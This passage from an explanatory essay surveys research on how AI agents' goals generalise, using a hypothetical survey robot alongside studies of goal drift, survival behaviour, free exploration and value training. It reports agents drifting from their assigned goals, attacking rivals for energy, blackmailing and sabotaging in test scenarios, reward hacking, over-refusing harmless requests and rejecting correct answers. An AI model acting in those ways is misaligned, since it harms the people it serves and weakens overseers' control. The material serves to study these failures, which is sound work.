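Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and count good judgement as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls it an open challenge to distinguish acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives, from pursuing a mistaken reading of what the commander wanted.

### Profit, emissions and habit

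Saebo and colleagues built on *Technical Report*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), which measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. A language model managed the fund, with a system prompt either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model could not do both, because the profitable companies were the polluting ones. It received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but none contained an instruction to switch.

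The score compares each run with a run without pressure:

drift = share of the budget that served the goal without pressure − share that served it under pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. With a plain prompt, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when their goal was profit, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The models may care more about the climate than about a fund's returns, but Arike and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the messages on the two sides may have differed in subtle ways. They noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into these models. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that it had only one goal and should ignore the other, greatly reduced the drift.

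A second experiment suggests a cause that has little to do with values. The agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then return to the emissions goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they drifted, and they were worse at selling their old polluting stocks than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. In 240 runs, its purchases never drifted, although it sometimes kept a few old stocks. At first glance, the other agents seem to have come to treat profit as an end rather than a means.

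To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with long, meaningless filler. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then kept the first phase but replaced all the agent's actions in it with repeated nonsense. The more of this nonsense the context contained, the more the agents failed to take up their goal. Presumably no model prefers nonsense, so the agents seem to have been continuing a pattern. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

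*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers who tested the coding agents, repeated this work with newer models and an even more explicit prompt. It found practically no drift from the profit goal over 30 rounds, except in GPT-4o mini, the one older model. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from that goal, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all of the investment tests.

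GPT-5 mini appears in both studies. In the fund it kept to profit under pressure, and even recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but as a coding agent it gave up efficiency completely. A general tendency to obey or disobey doesn't explain both results. The model may give much more weight to security than to emissions, or it may treat comments in code as more authoritative than emails from shareholders. Weak wording is unlikely to be the reason, since the coding rules ran to many lines of capital letters and examples.

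One version of the prompt used by Menon and colleagues was closer to an open-ended goal, because it didn't explicitly require the whole budget, including money already invested in stocks, to serve the goal. With this version, GPT-5 mini no longer followed the goal perfectly. The researchers suggest that it may have been unsure what the prompt meant, or may have interpreted it in a way that suited its existing preferences.

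If the second possibility, biased reading, is real, an agent's standing values could determine how it interprets "explore" without it breaking any instruction. A survey robot that favours safety might recheck an old boiler, while one that favours saving energy might visit only new rooms, and both could honestly report that they had done what they were told. Menon and colleagues cannot distinguish biased reading from confusion, because one missing sentence could cause either.

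Another of their tests had a similar weakness. They used the system prompt to tell the agents to maximise profit, then had a user ask them to minimise emissions. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did what the user asked. The researchers didn't also run the test with the two goals swapped, so the models might have favoured either lower emissions or the latest request.

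Menon and colleagues' hospital experiment is hard to reconcile with agents having a strong standing value of protecting people. The agents were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency queue. Messages urged them to prioritise patients by how ill they were instead, and each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first. But the rule may have been easy to follow because it was simple, and there were only five runs per condition. The agents may also have recognised that nobody was really dying, since models mentioned in some transcripts that they might be taking part in a test.

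### Treasure behind poison

Other researchers have looked for a security objective that protects the agent itself. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a grid world where agents use up energy and die when they run out. In one experiment, they instructed an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. They also warned it that it would have to cross poison, which would soon kill it. In a comparison condition, the route was safe.

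| Model | Followed the instruction, safe route | Followed the instruction, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Some agents hesitated at the edge of the poison or turned back. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models learn a survival instinct from human writing and that larger models are better at overriding it.

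All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o mini's fall from 50% to 33% is a difference of one trial. A fall from six out of six to two out of six is more convincing, particularly since three models showed it, but the difference is still only four trials per model.

The agents that turned back may not have been putting survival before the task. The models that always followed the instruction advanced about 7 squares on average on the poisoned route, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe one. If the poison killed them before they reached the treasure, going in achieved nothing. An agent whose only goal was the treasure would also have had a reason to stay alive and look for another way. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure and then die, so that turning back would clearly mean giving up the treasure.

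In another experiment, the wording of the prompt greatly changed how some models behaved. Two agents with little energy stood next to each other in a world without food, and each could attack the other to take its remaining energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 50% to 0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy.

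Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change shows a genuine instinct, since it attacked less when an added sentence told it that it was playing a game. But the original prompt already described a game without calling it one, with energy points, a grid and a rule for killing other agents. A model trained on many survival stories may continue one of them, and the added sentence may just have suggested a friendlier story. This matters for prediction because a model playing a desperate survivor could behave quite differently when it manages somebody's files.

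In the same grid, when food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini settled near the food, while GPT-4o agents kept moving around the whole map. Neither group had been asked to explore, so the two models seem to have had different default goals once they had enough food.

### Told to explore freely

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave an instruction much closer to the survey robot's. They put language models into three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task. The prompt asked them to explore freely and gather as much useful information as they could, in at most 100 steps. The researchers had listed the things in each world that a competent explorer should discover, such as places, important objects and ways of using them:

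coverage = discoveries on the list that the agent made ÷ all discoveries on the list

Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% across the three worlds, GPT-4.1 averaged 49%, and three small open models averaged between 22% and 31%. Many agents stopped before using all their steps. In the household, for example, GPT-4.1 stopped after about 25 of its 100 steps, when it had found roughly half of what was there. The instruction set a maximum but no minimum, so the model had to decide how much was enough.

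These differences could reflect skill as much as preference. A weak model may get lost or repeat itself even if it favours thoroughness. The most helpful comparison is of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. The training raised its average success on tasks from 25% to 68%, but when it explored the same worlds freely, its coverage fell from 22% to 13%. It stopped after 7 to 12 steps on average, compared with 37 to 63 before the training.

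Nobody had told the model to save steps, and the task reward, as Ye and colleagues describe it, had no penalty for using them. The model seems to have carried over a habit of doing a few useful things and finishing. An efficiency objective would be too simple an explanation, though an observer could easily mistake the habit for one. After the same kind of training, another model, Qwen3-4B, took more steps in the household than before and still discovered slightly less.

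The coverage score also depends on an assumption about what exploring is for. An agent that spent its 100 steps checking every object in the kitchen for fire risks might score badly, even though it was prompted only to find useful information.

Agents can also explore for too long. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching a topic after they have found the information they needed, because a temporary subgoal has replaced the task. In teams of agents, a member assigned to check answers may reject correct ones because it puts too much weight on approving only answers that are beyond doubt. This role acts like a security objective, putting protecting users from errors ahead of finishing the task. The role is part of the team's design, so a different agent assigned to it might also reject correct answers.

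### Told to do what they want

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed even the request for information. He told the agents in their prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each, with each run lasting ten cycles of thinking and acting. The agents could save notes for later cycles and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly.

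In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. In all their runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy. Grok 4 did something different each time.

One o3 agent decided to build up knowledge and began with ant colonies. It invented a "negative pheromone" that would steer simulated ants away from bad paths, and noticed that this could also guard against dangerous actions. It then wrote a program to test the idea and, because it couldn't run the program, found four bugs by reading the code. Nobody had asked for a safety device, but the agent probably wasn't exploring for the sake of security, since the idea came up halfway through a project about ants. An Opus agent with the same freedom started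 from a puzzle about whether a ship stays the same when all its planks are replaced, and ended up discussing what kind of consciousness it might have.

Three runs per model is very few, but the consistency is unlikely to be due to chance. If each run had shown one of the three patterns at random, the chance that at least three of the six models would each repeat one pattern in all three runs would be about 2%. Szeider also used settings that left little randomness in the models' wording, which would make repeated runs more alike. This can't explain everything, since Grok 4 had the least random setting and still varied.

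The prompt explains some of what the agents did. It described them as agents "designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles, had a memory and had to choose what to explore. An agent that then writes about memory and existence may be responding to that wording. But all the models received the same prompt, and GPT-5 and o3 didn't turn to those topics. The prompt can therefore explain the range of topics better than the differences between models. Szeider didn't vary the prompt, so we don't know whether Opus would still turn to philosophy if it described a workshop with a list of tools.

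*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) objects to calling any of this curiosity. A language model draws its next words from probabilities fixed by its training and the current text, so on this view its exploration is random variation. To be curious in the full, open-ended sense, an agent would have to come up with its own subject to investigate, without anyone specifying it. Szeider's agents did choose their own topics, though their prompt urged them to. For predicting an agent's behaviour, whether the same model makes the same kind of choice again matters more than the label. An agent may also investigate something for a reason that has little to do with its instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in a July incident seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand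 how their evaluation was scored.

None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after their session ended. This is weak evidence against the idea that models will seek power or protect themselves whenever they have no other task. But the agents had only a notebook and an operator to write to, and nothing threatened them during the ten cycles.

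## Predicting and steering how a goal will generalise

Watching an agent act freely rarely shows why it acts as it does. To find out whether a security objective competes with exploration, limits it or has replaced its purpose, designers need to test the agent in situations where each possibility would lead to a different choice.

### Tests for the three relations

A single experiment could cover all three. Suppose the survey robot can choose between a safe corridor, which holds 3 units of new information, and an unfamiliar room. The designers vary the chance that the room will destroy the robot. Separately, they vary how much new information the room holds, and they record how much it takes to draw the robot in:

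| Chance of destruction | Trades information against risk (weight 20) | Has a 20% ceiling on risk | Explores only to find hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 3 units | More than 3 units | Never enters |
| 10% | More than 5 units | More than 3 units | Any amount |
| 30% | More than 9 units | Never enters | Any amount |

The robot that trades information against risk requires 2 more units of information for every additional 10 points of risk. For the table, we assume that the hazard-seeking robot can inspect a dangerous room from the doorway, so danger doesn't deter it. If someone switched off the boiler in an unexplored boiler room, the other two robots would be more likely to enter, while the hazard-seeking robot would no longer prioritise the room.

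In a mixed case, a robot might value novelty and hazards separately, as Brown and Young's maze agents valued colours and shapes. It would enter the harmless room for more than 3 units, and a possible hazard would lower that figure. Designers could run the same test for an efficiency objective by varying how much battery charge the robot needs to reach the room instead of varying the danger.

The test has to separate danger from novelty. Every new room in training was a possible hazard, so testing the robot in more buildings like that wouldn't show which of the two it avoids. The test also has to rule out a lack of skill, since a robot that can't open the door looks just like one that refuses to. To check for this, the designers could briefly train a copy of the robot to enter, as in Shah and colleagues' test of capability.

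Even a clean result depends on what the robot believes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Similarly, a hazard-seeking robot will enter a harmless room if it doesn't know the room is harmless. So the designers would need rooms of a kind the robot has learned to recognise as safe.

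A robot's behaviour can't show that it has a ceiling either, because "never enters" only means that it refused the largest amount on offer. A robot with a weight of 1,000 on risk has no ceiling, but at a 30% chance of destruction it would refuse anything up to 303 units.

A test also becomes a worse guide to how a model behaves elsewhere if designers train on it. Researchers at Anthropic tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing engineers and sabotaging rivals in fictional scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on similar scenarios lowered the rate of bad behaviour in the test but not on separate measures that the training didn't resemble.

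### Predicting side effects before training

Brown and Young used latent policy gradients to predict, from the training pipeline alone, much of what their maze agents would prefer. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, attempted something similar for language models. They trained copies of four open models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. They then measured how the training had shifted the other values, using 11,188 scenarios, each with two values that called for different actions.

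Their measure starts with a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model's actions fit a value. If a is the score before training and a′ the score after it:

- shift = (a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a), if the score rises
- shift = (a′ − a) ÷ a, if it falls

For instance, if training a model to be curious lowered its caution score from 0.6 to 0.45, the shift would be −0.25. A shift of −1 would mean that the model never sided with caution after the training.

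Liu and colleagues tried to predict these shifts from the untrained models. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods, which compared patterns inside the model on answers that supported or opposed each value, reached 0.45. So a designer who looks for clashes by reading a list of values may get very little warning. For example, Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which few people would guess from the word "empathetic".

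A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Any method that treats the effect of A on B as equal to the effect of B on A could have reached at most about 0.89, so there is plenty of room for improvement. The scenarios also forced a choice between two actions, and nobody knows whether the predictions would hold for an instruction as loose as "explore".

### Training where the goals come apart

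The most direct way to steer a goal is to train in situations where the intended goal and its rivals earn different rewards. Langosco and colleagues could do this in CoinRun because they knew which proxy to worry about. With an open-ended goal, designers may not know, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* hands the search to an adversary, a procedure that looks for levels on which the agent does badly. The adversary's target is regret:

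regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent gets

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose one training building in 1,000 contains a new, plainly harmless room. A hazard-seeking robot scores 0 there and a perfect 1 everywhere else, for an average of 0.999. If training stops once the robot is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop with this robot. The paper proves the general result that, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy can pass as nearly optimal whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the tolerance.

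Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The adversary would repeatedly put the hazard-seeking robot in the building with the harmless room, where its regret is 1.

A policy within ε of the minimax optimum is guaranteed to get within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. This is because the agent is assumed to see the whole level, so one policy could act perfectly in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained agent's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and so is its regret on any mixture it meets in deployment. A survey robot sees only part of its building, so it can't avoid some regret, and the guarantee is weaker.

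The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze, where a mouse earns points for cheese or for opening chests:

| Maze | Usual training level | Separating level |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The experiments varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and used three algorithms. Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws levels at random from the fixed mixture. Robust prioritised level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and trains only on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce more like them.

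Domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were separating levels. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. Every regret-based method learned the right goal in the corner maze at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret worked best, and was robust in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was a separating level.

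That exact calculation requires a program that can solve each maze. Without one, the researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever got on a level as their estimate of the best achievable reward. In keys and chests, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck when there are only three chests, so the adversary had no reliable measure of how much reward the agent was missing. Exploration seems especially prone to this problem, because nobody knows what a perfect explorer would have found in an unfamiliar building.

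The regret-based methods also failed when separating levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When there were none, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create them.

Minimax regret has a more basic limitation for open-ended goals. It measures regret against the reward and assumes the reward is right in the separating levels. The survey robot gets no reward for returning to a room where gas has started to leak, so ignoring the leak causes no regret, and the adversary has no incentive to train the robot on it. Minimax regret can help a robot learn the goal its designers rewarded, but it can't determine what the robot should do in cases they left open.

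### Putting the goal into words

Designers could also tell the agent what they want. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Starace investigated this in 2023 by giving agents plain-language descriptions of their tasks, to make them more likely to learn the intended goal.

A description helps only if the agent has a reason to use it. If every training building comes with the sentence "Find new rooms, including harmless ones", the robot can ignore the sentence and score just as well. The designers would have to vary the sentence, for example by requesting new rooms in some buildings and hazards in others, and match the rewards to the request so that a robot would lose points by ignoring it.

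Language models already have some grasp of what the words in a goal mean, so a designer has to decide how much to spell out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Kundu and colleagues compared models trained on detailed principles with models trained on one general principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The general principle worked surprisingly well, and the model trained on it detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback. But specific principles gave more control over the behaviour they named, and a designer would need that control to make sure a survey includes closets.

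*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that training a model on a set of principles teaches it which answers count as compliant, not what the principles mean. The paper also points out that a text asking for both helpfulness and harmlessness states a conflict without resolving it. The instruction to "explore, but be safe" has the same problem.

A team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash to have a short list of desirable traits, using documents that described Gemini as having them and sample conversations that displayed them. For one trait, "appropriate agency", the sample conversations showed the model asking for clarification when a request was unclear. The trained model overgeneralised this behaviour and asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

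This closely resembles Gopher's "What's 6?", but in a much more recent model. Each training example was reasonable, but too few of them showed cases where the model should not ask. According to the team, a model shown too many examples of "if X then Y" learns "always do Y". They now use a language model to scan each dataset for repeated patterns before training.

They also found that their early models could list the traits after reading the documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better, and the sample conversations improved results on all four of the team's safety tests, which differed from the training data. The document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but the team didn't test how much these explanations contributed.

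### Which motives get practice

A reward constrains an AI system's motives even less than its actions. For example, a survey robot that runs on a language model gets the same reward for entering an unseen room whether its written reasoning is about mapping or about danger.

Some AI safety researchers distinguish between a model trying different actions during reinforcement learning and trying different motives for those actions. Motives here are broad internal features that help determine how the model acts across many situations, not feelings. When an action succeeds, training may strengthen the motive that went with it. If so, developers could influence how a model generalises by influencing which motives it tries. They could do this by prompting it, discarding runs with the wrong motive, adjusting its internal activity, or giving it a way to report that a task's reward is broken.

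The evidence for this is indirect. Training a model on insecure code did much less damage to its behaviour when the users had asked for the code for a class. Inoculation prompting has also worked in reinforcement learning, where it changed how the model generalised without changing its behaviour in training. Training on correct answers still increased reward hacking when the reasoning behind them dwelt on ways to exploit the task. None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of a motive from the effect of the action or the prompt, as proponents of the idea acknowledge.

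In principle, the approach is better than penalties because it doesn't discourage any action that earns reward, so training puts less pressure on the model to work around it. But developers mostly see the motives that a model states. If they keep only the runs in which the robot says it is curious, they may get a robot that seeks hazards but says it is curious. A capable model might also choose which motives to display during training and so influence what it becomes.

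### Teaching the reason with the rule

Anthropic explains the rules in Claude's constitution instead of only stating them. Two experiments from 2026 compare training with and without reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI system resisted a temptation. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour in the test scenarios only slightly, from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about its ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The AI system behaved equally well in these transcripts but discussed its values more often. Training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

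Their most efficient dataset, in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, was less like the test. It matched the improvement with roughly a tenth as much text as the original transcripts, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution; without it, the rate was 19%.

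These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the rewritten answers were probably better in other ways too. Anthropic was also testing its own models with its own scenarios. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, and found that the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Whether it lasts may depend on the later training. In an experiment that used documents to teach a model compassion for animals, the advantage over ordinary instruction training disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

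Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a more controlled comparison on a narrower problem. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?". Kim and Kim took 256 examples of refusals and made three versions of each, with a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), an explanation of the danger, or both. They mixed these with ordinary examples and trained several small open models. The table gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that two of the models answered properly:

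| Training answers contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 46% | 55% |
| Reason only | 65% | 76% |
| Stock refusal, then reason | 40% | 52% |

Reasons helped a lot by themselves, but not after a stock refusal. Kim and Kim think the stock phrase teaches models to react to superficial cues, such as the words "blow up". Moving the phrase to the end of the answer raised Llama's figure from 40% to 56%. Reasons that named the specific danger worked better than general ones. The training answers in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) also give the reason before a standard refusal.

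On one set of plainly harmful requests, both models did slightly worse after training on reasons alone, complying 6% of the time, compared with 2% or less after training on reasons and the stock phrase together. But reasons, with or without the stock phrase, helped against prompts designed to trick models into complying. Mistral complied about 27% of the time after training on stock refusals, and 15% or 16% when the answers included reasons.

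A survey robot might be given the rule "Don't enter the boiler room" because the boiler gives off dangerous fumes when it is running. A robot that has learned only the rule may avoid every room with a boiler, or every room with pipes. If it has learned the reason, it can go in when the boiler is off, and it might also stay out of a garage with a car running. Neither experiment tested how models explore. Both measured whether models avoided specific harms or needless refusals.

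### Inferring values that nobody has shown

A reason also lets an agent work out what people would want in cases that no rule mentions. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of doing this the value generalisation problem. An AI system can learn some of a person's values by watching what she does, but she will never demonstrate most of them. His own example is that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one.

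The problem grows with the system's abilities, because a system that can affect more things needs to know what people think about more things. An exploring agent faces this problem early because it keeps reaching places where nobody has told it what matters.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. People can guess that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom because they assume he cares about his health. In the proposed formula, the value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself, r(o), plus its effect on other outcomes x that the person cares about:

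V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every such x

Impact(o, x) = expected value of how x turns out if o happens − expected value of how x turns out if o doesn't happen

Suppose the survey robot finds a laboratory freezer and could open it to look inside. The owner has never mentioned freezers, but the robot knows that she values her samples at 100 if they survive and 0 if they spoil. If the samples have a 99% chance of surviving with the door shut and a 90% chance if the robot opens it, opening the door has an impact of 90 − 99 = −9. The robot should look only if she would value what it learns at more than 9. If the freezer is empty, the impact is zero, and the robot can look freely.

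De Font-Reaulx argues that common methods for learning values from behaviour would miss this because they represent a person's values as a single score for each outcome. A robot that watches the owner shut the freezer might learn that she likes shut freezers, but it would have no basis for guessing that she would also object if it unplugged the freezer to charge itself.

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the proposed solution but doesn't test it on a trained system. The solution needs an accurate picture of the owner's basic values and beliefs. If she leaves her samples at room temperature because she wrongly thinks they are stable, the robot has to decide whether to act on what she wants or what she would want if she knew better. De Font-Reaulx leaves that kind of question open.

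He also assumes that the AI system already aims to satisfy the values it infers. Goal misgeneralisation can make that assumption false. A hazard-seeking robot might correctly predict that the owner wants the costume store mapped and still not go in.

### Wanted limits and unwanted replacements

Designers sometimes want one goal to shape another. Most people who ask a robot to explore would want it to stay out of rooms where it could hurt someone, even if they didn't say so. Designers may even want one goal to replace the other. SAFARI's engineers deliberately made finding hazards the purpose of the search, and a company that hires a security tester likewise wants its network searched for weaknesses.

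A wanted limit removes options without changing the order of those that remain. Suppose three unexplored rooms are left, and the designers want a 20% ceiling on risk:

| Room | New information | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Costume store | 4 units | 0% |
| Paint store | 2 units | 10% |
| Furnace room | 9 units | 40% |

Without a limit, the robot should prefer the furnace room, then the costume store, then the paint store. With the limit, it should skip the furnace room but still visit the costume store before the paint store. If it goes to the paint store first and never visits the costume store, the security objective has done more than limit it. A strong enough preference for possible hazards could produce the same order, so the designers should also test the robot with only the costume store available and see whether it goes in.

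The same check works for software. Someone might ask a coding agent to explore an unfamiliar codebase without running anything that could delete data. If the limit works as intended, the agent still reads the dull parts, such as old documentation and the code that formats dates. An agent whose purpose has shifted might list vulnerabilities without explaining what the program does. The list could be useful, but it isn't what the user asked for.

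If the limit protects people, the designers should also check that it still holds when there is nothing left to explore.

If designers write the limit as a constraint in the reward, they have a fixed number to check, though training can still teach the robot something else. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a passage in Anthropic's constitution that describes clear rules as predictable and easy to evaluate, but liable to go wrong in unforeseen situations, where judgement can adapt. Designers could use a firm rule for the few places the robot must never enter and explain the reasons behind everything else.

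They could also test the robot in a building with no dangers, before and after its safety training. A limit on risk should make no difference there. If the robot maps half as many rooms after the training, or only the rooms with pipes, the training has changed what it explores for.
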